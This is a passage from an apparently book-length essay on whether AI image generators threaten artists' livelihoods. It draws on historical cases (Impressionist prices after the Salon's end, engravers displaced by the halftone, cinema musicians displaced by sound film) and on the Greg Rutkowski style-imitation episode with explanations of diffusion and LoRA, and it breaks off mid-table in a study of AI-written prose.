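His explanation starts with the Salon. A jury dominated by members of the state's Academy of Fine Arts chose what hung there, and a painter it rejected could hardly reach critics, important dealers or wealthy collectors. The jury preferred large figure paintings planned in detail through preparatory drawings. Claude Monet worked out his pictures while painting them, which suited small canvases. He tried twice to give the jury what it wanted. He abandoned the first attempt, a 15-by-20-foot painting of a forest picnic, and the jury rejected the second in 1867.

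In 1874 Monet, Edgar Degas, Camille Pissarro and others held their own show of 165 works by 30 artists, and the group kept exhibiting until 1886. Other independent exhibitions followed, including one founded in 1884 that had no jury. Young painters no longer needed official approval, but they needed critics to notice them among many rivals. This rewarded painters who could quickly make a conspicuous break with earlier styles, as Georges Seurat did in 1886 with a large picture built from dots of colour. Galenson argues that this competition for attention led van Gogh and Paul Gauguin to depart from how things look and, in the next century, produced a long run of radical styles.

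The new market explains the timing better than the camera does. Photography arrived in 1839, but painters moved away from representing the visible world in the 1880s, just as the Salon lost its dominance. But Galenson himself dates the Impressionist style to the late 1860s and early 1870s, before the group's first exhibition, so the new market can't have created that style and can only explain why styles multiplied afterwards.

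The camera doesn't explain the origin of Impressionism very well either. Hertzmann thinks the blurs and other imperfections of early photographs probably influenced the Impressionists, which would make photography a source of ideas rather than a competitor they had to avoid. They used short strokes of bright colour, often outdoors, to record what they saw. Since a camera also records what is in front of it, it seems unlikely that they were trying to get away from photography. The tin paint tube, which dates from the 1830s, may have mattered more because it let painters work entirely outdoors.

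None of the leading Impressionists had lost a trade to the camera, either, so they were not the displaced painters in step 2 of the artists' argument. They all took up painting after photography was invented. Pissarro, the oldest, turned nine in 1839, the year the daguerreotype was introduced, and Monet and Pierre-Auguste Renoir were born later.

### What buyers paid after 1880

Galenson's case is mostly a narrative, but sales records can test part of it. For *Liberalizing Art* (2019), Etro, Marchesi and Stepanova used dealers' account books, auction records and museum archives to collect data on about 20,000 sales, from 1859 to 1900, of paintings by artists active in Paris. Nearly 2,000 of the sales were of works by the Impressionists, a group in which they include Édouard Manet and later painters such as van Gogh. These works sold for an average of 3,757 francs, compared with 9,814 for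 works by painters who had won the Salon's higher medals, whom the economists call insiders.

While the state ran the Salon, each additional picture an Impressionist showed there raised the price of that painter's work by about 30 percent over the following year. Insiders gained nothing from showing another. So buyers were paying in good part for the jury's approval. Renoir told his dealer that Paris had barely fifteen art lovers capable of liking a painting without it.

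The government gave up the Salon at the end of 1880. Etro and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare Impressionist prices with insiders' prices before and after that change, controlling for each picture's size, subject, painter and buyer. Relative to insiders' prices, Impressionist prices rose to about four times their earlier level. For sales between Parisians, which exclude the growing American demand, I calculate from their estimate that the figure is about 2.4 times. The rise also appears when they follow individual paintings that sold more than once, 129 of them by Impressionists, so a change in the quality of the pictures on sale can't explain it.

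They also tested false dates for the reform. They found no effect when they used 1874, the year of the first Impressionist exhibition, and the rise appeared only after 1879. That counts against Galenson's emphasis on the exhibitions, although an exhibition could have built painters' reputations some years before it earned them money.

The fourfold figure may overstate how much Impressionist prices rose, because the reform also hurt the comparison group. Insiders lost their privileged position, and their average price peaked in 1880 and then fell. If Impressionist prices had doubled while insiders' prices halved, the method would also show a fourfold rise. A separate test on Impressionist prices in Paris found a jump of 60 percent around 1880. Etro and colleagues concede that taste may have shifted at the same time. They measured prices, not styles, and they offer the link between the freer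 market and the artistic revolutions of the next century only as a possibility.

Their data also bear on the camera's effect, though they did not set out to test it. In the 1870s, more than thirty years after the daguerreotype, the most expensive living painters in Paris were academics such as Jean-Léon Gérôme and Ernest Meissonier, whose smooth, highly finished pictures could sell for over 100,000 francs. In the same decade, an auction of Impressionist works went so badly that one Pissarro sold for 7 francs. If photography had made careful realism worthless, these prices should have been reversed. Portraits in the data also averaged slightly more than landscapes. But the data are mostly resales of work by well-known artists, and fewer than one sale in twenty came straight from the painter. They therefore provide little evidence about ordinary portraitists. The painter and photographer Henri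 Le Secq said in 1863 that photography had killed their livelihood.

The Impressionists also waited a long time for their money. Pissarro complained in 1891 that neither of the two dealers he had tried would buy his work, and the group's prices rose sharply only after 1900. That was too late to support a portrait painter who lost his sitters in the 1840s.

### Whether an image generator would leave the same room

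If the market drove the change, the history of the camera is weak evidence that artists can escape automation by inventing new styles. In the 1880s, painters gained a way to reach buyers without a jury's permission, in large part because the government wanted to stop running exhibitions. Illustrators can already post pictures online without permission, so they have no equivalent barrier left to remove.

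If Hertzmann is right and the camera did push painters out of realism, they could turn to styles it couldn't reproduce, because a camera needs something to point at. Nobody could photograph Munch's heaven and hell, van Gogh's exaggerated colour or Whistler's haze, but an image generator will draw any of them on request. These are all visible in the finished picture, so a developer can train a model on them, and *Opt-In Art* suggests that a few examples are enough.

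Photographers did imitate painters. From about 1885, a movement called the Pictorialists posed their subjects like figures in paintings and manipulated prints in the darkroom to get a soft, atmospheric look. Hertzmann illustrates this with a Whistler night scene from the early 1870s and a Clarence White photograph made more than thirty years later, in 1908. The Pictorialists were imitating one family of looks, and doing so took a good deal of skilled labour.

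Painters copied one another much faster. Pissarro had taken up Seurat's dots by 1885, and in 1887 a colleague reported that Seurat was reluctant to exhibit for fear of being copied. Seurat said that the more painters used the technique, the less originality any of them would have, and that once everyone used it people would look for something new. This is step 4 of the artists' argument, with human imitators. Inventing a style still earned painters a reputation, partly because critics cared who had been first and partly because copying was such hard work. Pissarro gave up the dots after a few years because he found them monotonous, but a client with an image generator can imitate the style without painting any.

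Hertzmann expected image generators to follow photography's path. In 2018 he predicted that artists would adopt AI tools after some controversy, and that the tools might even stimulate older media. In *When Machines Change Art*, an essay from December 2022, he dismisses the danger to art but calls the danger to working illustrators and concept artists real, and regards it as a labour problem. He writes that traditional roles shrink while the range of roles grows. To the 1840 question of whether photography would hurt artists' jobs, he answers yes if "artists" means people who painted, and no if it means everyone we would call an artist today. The broader definition is little comfort to a painter in 1840, and Hertzmann admits that adapting to the new tools won't work for everyone.

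He also thinks people won't want imitations, such as pictures in the style of van Gogh, for long. He cites the Pictorialists, photographers who copied painting to win recognition as artists, and whose successors stopped once museums accepted photography. But a publisher who wants a cover in a popular style isn't seeking recognition for a new medium, and has no reason to stop wanting one.

In an April 2026 interview with the editor of an online art magazine (Bauman 2026, *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*), Hertzmann still ranked photography among the most useful precedents, but he described a difference that matters more. People could always tell a photograph from a painting, he said, and now they often can't tell whether a picture came from AI. He was thinking of society at large, but the point weakens his own analogy. A painter who left realism made pictures that no buyer would mistake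 for photographs, so the new style showed that a person had made them. Hertzmann adds that people now reject even handmade pictures if they look like AI. An artist whose style the generators can imitate may therefore lose customers who suspect the artist of copying AI.

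## Wood engravers and cinema musicians: two trades displaced by a single machine

Painters could avoid competing with the camera by no longer copying appearances, but engravers made their living by copying other people's pictures, so in 1839 they seemed the most likely to lose work to it. Delaroche expected them to be safe, and they were for about forty years.

### Why photographs needed engravers

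For most of the nineteenth century, nearly every picture in a magazine was first cut by hand. A wood engraver took a drawing on a block of boxwood and cut away everything that should print white. The remaining surface stood as high as metal type, so a printer could lock the block into a page of text and print words and picture together. *Graphic Versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction* (Fawcett, 1986) gives this as the reason wood engraving was cheaper and more convenient than its rivals. For a view of London in 1842, the Illustrated London News bolted together as many as sixty blocks cut by nineteen engravers.

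Printers could not put a photograph directly on the press. Each daguerreotype was unique, with no negative to print from. A calotype negative could yield many paper prints, but the photographer had to expose each one separately, and a publisher who wanted photographs in a book had to paste them in. The prints also tended to fade. In 1840 Joseph Berres published a pamphlet in Vienna with pictures printed from daguerreotypes he had etched with acid. Rooseboom, who doubts that the camera did painters much harm, suspects that one plate could not supply even an edition of 200, because the two known copies contain different pictures.

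His study of Dutch prints made between 1839 and 1870 shows that publishers instead paid printmakers to copy photographs. The publisher G. T. N. Suringar wanted a portrait of the poet Hendrik Tollens with the accuracy of a photograph, so he commissioned a daguerreotype. He then had to pay for a steel engraving of it, because that was the only way to print it. Just over a third of the roughly 200 portraits by the lithographer J. P. Berghaus in the Rijksmuseum's print room are copies of photographs. Printmakers usually followed the photograph closely, but they could correct it. Slow photographic plates needed strong light, so the theologian J. J. Prins squints in his photograph, but his eyes are open in the lithograph.

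Printmakers also covered the news, and could prepare a print before the event took place. One Amsterdam publisher had his print of the unveiling of Rembrandt's statue ready seven weeks before the ceremony in May 1852. When the French photographer Nadar brought his giant balloon to the city in 1865, the surviving photographs showed it only on the ground. Rooseboom thinks the photographer who took them didn't try to capture the ascent because his plates were so sensitive to blue that the balloon would have appeared as a dark blotch on a white sky.

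The evidence about the printmakers' income is weaker. Amsterdam's Chamber of Commerce reported in 1867 that the city's printers and lithographers were busy, but Rooseboom warns that the firms supplied this information themselves and gave no hard figures. He thinks the best sign that printmakers withstood competition from photography is how many pictures they kept making. He also notes that a newspaper's complaint that photography ruled over engravers dates from 1869, thirty years after the daguerreotype was introduced.

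Fawcett describes an engraving boom in Britain and France. By 1856 the Paris dealer Goupil was paying French engravers about £100,000 a year. Louis-Pierre Henriquel-Dupont spent six years engraving a huge mural by Delaroche, which Goupil published at a good profit. Photographers struggled to copy paintings because their plates responded mainly to blue and violet light, so a pale yellow robe could come out darker than a deep blue one. Even in 1873 the Florentine firm Alinari was selling reproductions of 365 paintings that it had made by photographing engravings of them.

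Some engravers did badly in these years for reasons that had little to do with the camera. Line engraving on copper, the slowest and most prestigious method, was already losing ground in the 1830s to cheaper kinds of handwork. A group of leading English engravers spent nearly two decades, at their own expense, on a series of prints of paintings in the National Gallery. By 1845 they had finished only 29 plates, and booksellers were remaindering the series.

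### The halftone

A printing press either puts ink on a spot or leaves it blank, so it can't print grey. Engravers varied the thickness and spacing of their lines, which the reader's eye blended into shades. The halftone process creates the same effect with dots and doesn't need an engraver.

A platemaker photographs the picture through a glass screen ruled with fine crossed lines, which break the image into a grid of dots. Bright areas make large dots on the negative and dark areas make small ones. The platemaker shines light through the negative onto a metal plate with a light-sensitive coating. The coating hardens where the negative is clear, and acid eats away the unprotected metal. This leaves raised dots, large where the picture is dark and tiny where it is pale. With a screen of 100 lines to the inch, each square inch contains 10,000 dots, too fine to notice at reading distance. A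 printer can lock the plate in beside the type, like a wood block.

Fawcett says that halftones spread rapidly in the later 1880s, once the crossed-line screen worked well, and made illustration much cheaper and faster. By 1900 the copying of pictures by hand, once the main business of printmakers, was close to extinction. Fawcett does not count the people who made prints, so it is not clear what share of engravers lost their jobs or what they did next. But the effect on individual engravers depended greatly on when they entered the trade. An engraver apprenticed at fourteen in 1840 was sixty by 1886 and could have spent a whole career in the trade, while one apprenticed at the same age in 1875 was only 39 when hand copying had nearly disappeared in 1900.

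The most ambitious engravers had tried to keep up. By the 1860s they could photograph an image directly onto the wood and cut through it. In the United States a new school of engravers, including Timothy Cole and Frederick Juengling, tried to remove every sign of their own hand. Juengling wanted to reproduce an image and never to interpret it, and some of his colleagues engraved the painter's brushmarks. But the halftone would soon supply faithful copies more cheaply. Interpreting the original more freely doesn't seem to have worked either. A French school of etchers had won a following for lively interpretations of Rembrandt and other old masters, but Fawcett says commercial etchers were displaced along with the engravers.

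In 1880 the French print scholar Georges Duplessis argued that because engraving had survived lithography, which had briefly seemed a serious danger, it would survive photography even more easily. His prediction held for about a decade. People who tell illustrators that painting survived the camera are making the same kind of argument.

Illustrators gained from this change. A halftone plate could reproduce a drawing or a painting directly, with no engraver in between to alter it. Printers had long wanted this. In 1850 the Amsterdam firm of M. H. Binger was already advertising a different process, glyphography, as a way to print an artist's own drawing unchanged for half the price of a wood engraving.

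Step 1 of the artists' argument, that the camera automated one kind of picture, is therefore true of 1850 but not of 1900. For forty years the camera gave printmakers new pictures to copy. Then platemakers combined it with the printing press, and printmakers lost most of their work. An engraver in 1860 who judged the camera by what it could do at the time would have badly underestimated the threat to the trade.

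### Sound film and the pit orchestra

The technology that displaced cinema musicians stayed much narrower. Silent films had live music, played by anything from a single organist to a full orchestra. By 1926 around 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York musicians' union magazine *Allegro* that paraphrases the historian Robin D. G. Kelley. They made up a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians, the national union.

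In August 1926 Warner Bros. released *Don Juan* with a recorded score. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) thought recorded music eliminated more jobs than the actors' recorded speech, because the same equipment supplied both and cinemas no longer needed musicians in the pit. There were 140 sound projectors in use in August 1927. At the start of 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had sound.

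Cinemas converted quickly because doing so could save them a lot of money. Allegro gives the cost of the equipment as $9,000 to $15,000, while a fifteen-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year. A cinema that dismissed such an orchestra would have recovered even the higher price within four months. A neighbourhood cinema with one organist on $75 a week, or $3,900 a year, would have needed more than two years to recover the lower price. Some small cinemas in Washington could not afford to convert and closed.

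Theatre musicians paid their union a 2 percent levy on their earnings, so its accounts show how quickly the work disappeared. In 1928–29, 19,780 musicians paid the levy. The number fell to 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded that sound films had displaced about half of them in two years. The estimate is reasonable, but the Depression also began in those two years, and some musicians may have stopped paying for other reasons. The figures also leave out most small-town players, who did not belong to the union.

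To separate the effect of sound films from that of the Depression, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) then surveyed Washington, D.C., which it believed had suffered less than other cities of its size. All the city's cinemas had converted to sound by mid-1930, and that October a new agreement between the union and the owners cut the orchestras.

| Washington cinemas | Permanent musicians before | Permanent musicians after |
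|---|---|---|
| 3 large downtown houses with stage shows | 78 | 61 |
| 5 first-class downtown houses, films only | 58 | 8 |
| 5 small downtown houses | 5 | 0 |
| 11 first-class neighbourhood houses | 15 | 1 |
| Smaller neighbourhood houses | 14 | 0 |
| 12 cinemas for Black audiences | 23 | 2 |

The large theaters kept most of their musicians because they also put on vaudeville and occasional concerts, which still needed live players. Where musicians only accompanied films, nearly all of them lost their jobs. Liu and colleagues also found, across two centuries of occupations, that people do better when a technology affects only some of their tasks.

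Meanwhile, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, quotes a Fox executive's estimate that cinemas did 30 percent more business in 1929 than in 1928. The extra spending did not help the pit musicians. In Bessen's cotton mills, making more cloth took more weavers because each loom still needed tending, but a film studio could record one orchestra and send the result to every cinema in the country. *Labor Troubles*, a book chapter on work in early sound film, reports that Joseph Weber, the union's president, said film music employed about 250 studio players in Hollywood in 1930. That is roughly one job for every ninety that musicians held in cinemas in 1926.

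### What the union tried

Musicians fought sound films early, and at first they won. In St. Louis in 1927 they got seven weeks' full pay for sitting idle while the films ran. One cinema there then kept seven players on a full week's pay to perform for about ninety seconds a show. The dispute turned violent in February 1928, when somebody bombed a cinema in East St. Louis. During a later dispute in Seattle, three cinemas belonging to one manager were dynamited. In Chicago, 700 musicians picketed during a three-day strike.

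The union's leaders were slow to see how many jobs were at risk. In August 1928, when the union had renegotiated about half of its contracts, Weber said it had lost only about 350 jobs nationally. By the end of that year as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work. When the union met in Denver in 1929, a writer in Time wondered whether the musician would go the way of the horse after the motor car.

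Weber responded mainly with advertising, which he hoped would turn the public against recorded music. One advertisement, which ran in some 600 newspapers according to Time's *Music*, showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. But audiences kept coming, and Allegro suggests that they liked hearing the same good performance every time, whereas live accompaniment had varied from one cinema to the next. The New York branch later picketed cinemas and asked people to boycott those without musicians, but gave up in July 1937.

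James Kraft's *Stage to Studio*, a history of American musicians and recording, attributes Weber's caution to a belief that resisting new technology was futile. Brooks (1997), whose review lists many errors in Kraft's account of the record industry but trusts his labour history, says this approach and the Depression made matters worse. Weber's successor, James Petrillo, who took over in 1940, called strikes against the record companies from 1942 to 1944 and again in 1948. He forced employers to pay into royalty funds for musicians displaced by recording. A cinema organist dismissed in 1930 would have waited more than a decade for this money.

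### How much room there was elsewhere

The bureau also traced 101 white musicians who had lost cinema jobs in Washington after October 1930. It did not trace the Black musicians, who had lost a larger share of their jobs. About a year later, 11 of the 101 had full-time work in music, mostly in restaurants and hotels. Another 19 played or taught part-time, 21 had left music for other jobs, and 22 had no work. Nine of those 22 had no family to support them. Twenty had left the city, and the bureau could not find out what had happened to the other 8.

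Some of the 11 had taken other musicians' places. The bureau found that hotels and restaurants had dismissed players and hired replacements from the cinemas. When a machine takes over one of ten niches, artists already working in the niches still open lose work in the same way.

Radio was the only growing employer, but it paid most musicians very little. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in all of 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. In April 1931 its 81 players earned an average of $63 over four weeks, while a cinema musician earned $75 to $90 a week.

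Cinemas had been a large part of the market for musicians. In 1931 the Washington union had 443 members who lived mainly by music, and 210 of them had permanent or temporary playing jobs. If those 210 included all 70 musicians still employed in the white cinemas, the rest of the city employed about 140. Another 100 people had just lost permanent cinema jobs, so there would have been about 310 jobs before sound, and the machine eliminated roughly three in ten. That corresponds to losing three niches in the ten-niche example, which predicts, with an elasticity of 1, that everyone left would earn 30 percent less. Union pay scales probably prevented that in Washington, so musicians lost jobs instead of pay. In St. Louis musicians also accepted a pay cut of $13 a week.

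Sound film did create new tasks. Projectionists had to keep discs in time with the picture and control the volume, and in Washington 34 assistants on about $15 a week became licensed operators on at least $40. The big cinema chains claimed that the extra operators they had hired outnumbered the 10,000 or so musicians who had lost their jobs. That looks like an exaggeration, since the projectionists' union, which also covered stagehands and studio mechanics, grew by fewer than 8,000 members between 1926 and 1931. The new jobs did not help the musicians, because the new operators were not former musicians. The projectionists also lost some of their gains. *Labor Troubles* describes how better equipment and standard prints made the work routine, and how New York's operators accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years.

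In Britain the change came even faster. *Screen Tests*, Izod's short history based on the Musicians' Union archive, reports 70 unemployed musicians in Scotland in September 1929, when 14 cinemas had sound equipment. A year later, between 480 and 500 musicians were unemployed and only 27 cinemas still lacked the equipment. The change was practically complete by January 1931. In June that year, according to Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates, 4,478 people in Great Britain were registered as unemployed musicians, but the Minister of Labour could not say how many had lost their jobs because of sound film.

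Izod also explains why teaching did not help the displaced musicians. Although the soundtrack could not teach an instrument, it removed much of the demand for lessons, because ambitious students had been learning in order to get the jobs that had just disappeared. Unemployed professionals were competing for whatever openings remained. Amateurs also had less reason to take lessons now that they had the wireless and the gramophone.

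The musicians were in a worse position than the engravers had been because they were displaced faster. Halftones took about thirteen years to go from spreading rapidly to almost completely replacing wood engravings. If working lives last forty years and ages are evenly spread, about a third of a trade would retire in that time. Only about one in twenty would have retired in the two years when half the cinema musicians disappeared from the union's levy. Yet the musicians kept more of their trade in the end, because people still wanted live music in hotels, concert halls and vaudeville houses, while a publisher with a halftone plate had no other use for an engraver.

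The musicians' case counts against the idea that a single-purpose machine is a mild threat. A soundtrack did only one thing, and musicians could do other paid work, but there was too little for everyone who needed it. Ethel Snowden, whose husband was Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked whether the unemployed musicians would not be better off as "butchers, bakers, or candle-stick-makers", which the union resented. In Washington, more of the displaced musicians had moved to other occupations than had found full-time work in music.

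## Greg Rutkowski and the imitation of a named artist

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released for free in late August 2022, could imitate particular painters, whereas the film soundtracks that replaced cinema orchestras did not copy any particular violinist. Within weeks, one of the names Stable Diffusion's users typed most often was Greg Rutkowski, a living illustrator in Poland.

Greg Rutkowski paints dragons, wizards and misty landscapes in a style he takes from classical painting. His work appears in the games Dungeons & Dragons, Magic: The Gathering and Horizon Forbidden West. In *It's terrifying*, a 2023 Creative Bloq interview, he says an illustration takes him 20 to 40 hours.

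### How often people typed his name

Greg Rutkowski's name is usually said to have been used 93,000 times in prompts. *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022), an MIT Technology Review article of 16 September, took that figure from Lexica, a website that tracked more than ten million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each had about 2,000 uses or fewer. Rutkowski's figure is an actual count, but it is less than 1 percent of what Lexica tracked. *Artificial intelligence* (Stew, 2023), an ITV News report from February, put his total at 300,000. In *AI*, a BBC story from that July, Rutkowski put it above 400,000.

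Rutkowski's name stood out most in Stable Diffusion prompts, though how often it appeared varied between collections. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found it in 41 percent of 72,980 prompts. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1.5 million prompts from Stable Diffusion's public test in August 2022. Of those that named anybody, 9.6 percent named Rutkowski, nearly seven times the share of the next most-named artist. But he was not among the ten most-named artists in the paper's prompts for Midjourney, a rival generator, in either July 2022 or late 2023. *Stylebreeder* (2024) ranked him third on the picture-making site Artbreeder, with 521,464 uses.

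Rutkowski's name became a popular prompt partly by luck. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered it as an example. He had also posted many good-quality pictures on ArtStation, a portfolio site for commercial artists, and described them in English for people who use screen readers. Those descriptions made excellent captions for training a model.

Many users seem to have typed Rutkowski's name as a general request for quality. He told Creative Bloq that it had become a "default prompt" in some generators. The most common phrases in the August 2022 prompts were also general requests for quality, such as "highly detailed" and "trending on artstation". Probably few of the people who typed his name were about to commission a painting, so its 93,000 uses represent far fewer than 93,000 lost sales.

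At first, Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name, to see whether a client had published one of his pieces, and found pictures he had not made. He worried that within a year nobody would be able to find his real work. He didn't blame the users, who he thought were enjoying "a cool experiment". Even an art director who would prefer his work to a machine's may never reach him if a search for his name returns pages of imitations.

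It is harder to say whether he lost money. He told ITV, "I've lost part of my career", but a few months later he told Creative Bloq that he was busy with new projects. He also felt lucky to work for fantasy games whose art directors "appreciate a human hand" and whose fans collect originals and follow particular artists. Neither interview gives a figure for his income. The best-known case of style imitation therefore shows what image generators could do, but is poor evidence about whether they took work from artists.

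### How a name comes to carry a style

Nobody programmed a Rutkowski style into Stable Diffusion. The model picked it up while learning to clean noise out of pictures.

In training, a program takes a captioned picture, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

When a is close to 1 the picture is almost intact, and when a is close to 0 it is almost pure static. A neural network receives the noisy picture x, the value of a and the caption, and predicts the noise that was added. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of each picture, with 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, which is why it can run on a home computer.

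To make a new picture, the program starts with random static. The network estimates the noise in it, the program removes part of that noise, and the two steps repeat a few dozen times. There is no original to recover, so the result is a picture that would be likely given the caption.

An image generator learns to associate an artist's name with a style from many captioned training pictures. Suppose noise partly obscures a picture captioned "castle, Greg Rutkowski". The network can predict the noise more accurately if it has learned the light, brushwork and colours that pictures with his name in the caption tend to share. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into numbers that the noise-removing network can use.

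The caption's pull is often weak, so most generators exaggerate it with a technique called guidance. During training, developers blank out the caption on a fraction of the examples, so that the same network also learns to guess with no caption at all. At each step of generation the program makes both guesses and combines them:

guess used = ε₀ + w · (ε_c − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the guess without the caption, ε_c is the guess with it, and w is the guidance strength. If the guess for one number is 0.20 without the caption and 0.26 with it, a strength of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.06 = 0.65. This is much further in the caption's direction than the network's own guess of 0.26. Guidance therefore makes images generated with "Greg Rutkowski" in the caption look more like his work, and more like one another.

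Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public, needed to imitate a style. The most direct test would be to train a series of models on different numbers of an artist's pictures, but they put the cost at about $10 million. Instead they compared styles that appeared more or less often in one finished model's training data. They took two sets of 400 styles, counted the training pictures of each, generated 1,000 new pictures per style, and used a program that measures stylistic similarity to compare the new pictures with the old. Similarity jumped at 112 training pictures for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. An art expert who rated pictures in 20 styles agreed with the placing of 95 percent of them.

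The method assumes that the model learns equally from every picture and that all styles are equally easy to learn. Some apparent exceptions arose because captions gave an artist's name in different forms. Gustav Adolf Mossa had only 19 pictures under his full name, but 15,850 were captioned with just "Mossa". If the estimate is about right, an artist with a few dozen captioned pictures online was fairly safe in 2022 from imitation by someone who only typed the artist's name. Rutkowski was more exposed because he had produced many pictures and they were well captioned.

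### The style disappears and returns

In late November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the prompt "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer worked as it had. "What did you do to Greg," one user asked, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Others accused the company of crippling the model.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied the common assumption that the company had deleted artists who complained, and Fortune (2022) also attributed the change to the way the tool encodes data. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque says the company had replaced the text encoder. OpenAI had trained the old one on an undisclosed collection with "loads of celebrities and artists". The new one was trained on a public collection with far fewer, so it barely recognised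 Rutkowski's name. Verma and colleagues also suspect the encoder, and their estimates fit this explanation, since the version 2 model they tested needed 185 pictures to imitate classical styles and 241 for modern ones.

Mostaque told users who wanted the artists back that they would "need to fine-tune back in". On 7 December Stability AI released version 2.1, which it said "brings back many of the old prompts" (*Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22*, 2022). By the summer of 2023 one user had fine-tuned a small add-on for Rutkowski's style. Harrison Dupré, who covered the episode for Futurism, thought it showed that once developers across the web have a model, it is too late for the company to change its mind.

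*Civiverse* (2024), a study of prompts for open-source image models, found that Rutkowski was still the most-named artist between September 2023 and April 2024, though only about 0.5 to 1.1 percent of prompts named him.

### A style in a small file

The usual way to make such an add-on is low-rank adaptation, often shortened to LoRA. Much of a neural network consists of large tables of weights, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. Low-rank adaptation freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

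new matrix = W + BA

A matrix W with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights. At rank 4, B has 768 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 768 columns. Each has 3,072 weights, for a total of 6,144, or about 1 percent of the original. At rank 32, the share is still only about 8 percent.

A reduces the 768 numbers passing through that part of the network to four, and B expands the four back to 768. So at rank 4 the add-on can change the network's output at that point in only four directions. This is enough for many styles because the model can already draw castles, faces and evening light, and only has to learn how one artist draws them. The finished file is small enough to email. Users can multiply BA by a number between 0 and 1 to weaken the style.

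In 2026, training an image generator to imitate a new style takes roughly ten to thirty pictures and less than an hour on a rented graphics processor, which costs a few dollars. Many generators don't need this training. A user uploads a picture or two, asks for a new one with the same look, and pays a few cents. *Opt-In Art* found that the original training data need not include the artist's work.

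This largely settles pursuit, the claim that generators soon imitate new styles. The technical delay is now an afternoon. The remaining delay is the time it takes for somebody to want a copy, which depends on how well known the style is. An obscure artist may go uncopied for years, but commercial success attracts imitators, so obscurity stops protecting the artist at about the time the style starts to earn money. Copyright law does little to lengthen the delay because it does not protect a style as such.

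### Dorothea Lange, Gordon Parks and the "photographic style"

A model can learn more than surface texture this way. For the photography magazine *Aperture*, the art historian Noam Elcott and the technologist Tim Trombley, both of Columbia University, trained adaptations on pictures that the American photographers Dorothea Lange and Gordon Parks took for the Farm Security Administration, a government agency, between the mid-1930s and the early 1940s. They used about a thousand pictures by Lange and more than 1,400 by Parks, all in the public domain (Elcott and Trombley, 2024, *Generative Style*).

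Researchers asked several models for "a photo of a farmer by Dorothea Lange". A commercial generator returned an image they thought suited a wine label. Stable Diffusion XL, a stronger open model, gave a generic farmer of the Great Depression. Their own adaptation produced hard sunlight, a frayed hat, a flat dusty landscape, overexposure at the bottom and a visible film edge, though the prompt had asked for none of these.

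The Parks adaptation also changed the composition. As Elcott and Trombley increased its strength in steps of 10 percent, the viewpoint on a construction worker dropped until he towered against the sky. Parks often photographed people from below in those years, so the model had learned a habit that he did not discuss in his 1948 book on portraiture. Elcott and Trombley call the results "(nearly) indistinguishable" from the originals, but they were judging their own models, and their only test is a page on which readers can try to pick out two real Langes from six pictures.

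Their larger argument is that a generator cannot make a photograph, only pictures in a "photographic style", because it has no lens and records no light. With a generator, choosing between a daguerreotype and a gelatin-silver print is the same sort of choice as one between a photograph and an anime drawing. Photography, which took the miniaturists' customers, is now one of the many styles that a generator can imitate.

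This partly supports the claim that generators can imitate every style, because a generator has no fixed look of its own for artists to avoid. But the same argument suggests that some photographers can escape the competition. A couple who want pictures of their own wedding, or an editor who needs proof that an event took place, need photographs taken there. Elcott and Trombley are more pessimistic. They worry that few people will put in the effort a good photograph requires when a prompt can produce a good-enough imitation.

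### Telling the copy from the original

In a small test for its report, ITV showed people one of Rutkowski's paintings beside three pictures generated with his name as a prompt, and most could not tell which was his. "That's really a bummer," Rutkowski said, and he asked what the purpose of "evolving as an artist" would then be. The BBC reported that even he would struggle to tell his own work from the imitations.

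ITV gave no count of viewers, and four small images on a screen are easier to confuse than four large ones. But the generators of early 2023 were much worse than today's, so the task has probably become harder. The main evidence on the other side is the 2025 comparison of twelve models, some already old. Hertzmann's remark that people often can't tell describes the current situation better, though it is an observation rather than a measurement.

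A test of whether people can recognize generated images also doesn't measure whether they would buy them. A reader may notice that a cover looks generated and buy the book anyway. Another may not notice and still prefer the human painter's picture because it is better. The most careful experiment on what people would buy used prose rather than images.

### An experiment with fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in those authors' styles. Writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's voice and details of what the passage should contain.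 The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on everything the author had published. They cut the books into short pieces, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained it to write the piece from the description. The descriptions served the same purpose as captions for pictures. The researchers kept the passages that contestants had to emulate out of the training data, and checked that the outputs did not repeat the books word for word.

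Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. Some were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 were college-educated members of the public. The paper reports odds ratios, which convert to these shares:

| Readers and question | Chose AI when it had only a prompt | Chose AI after fine-tuning |
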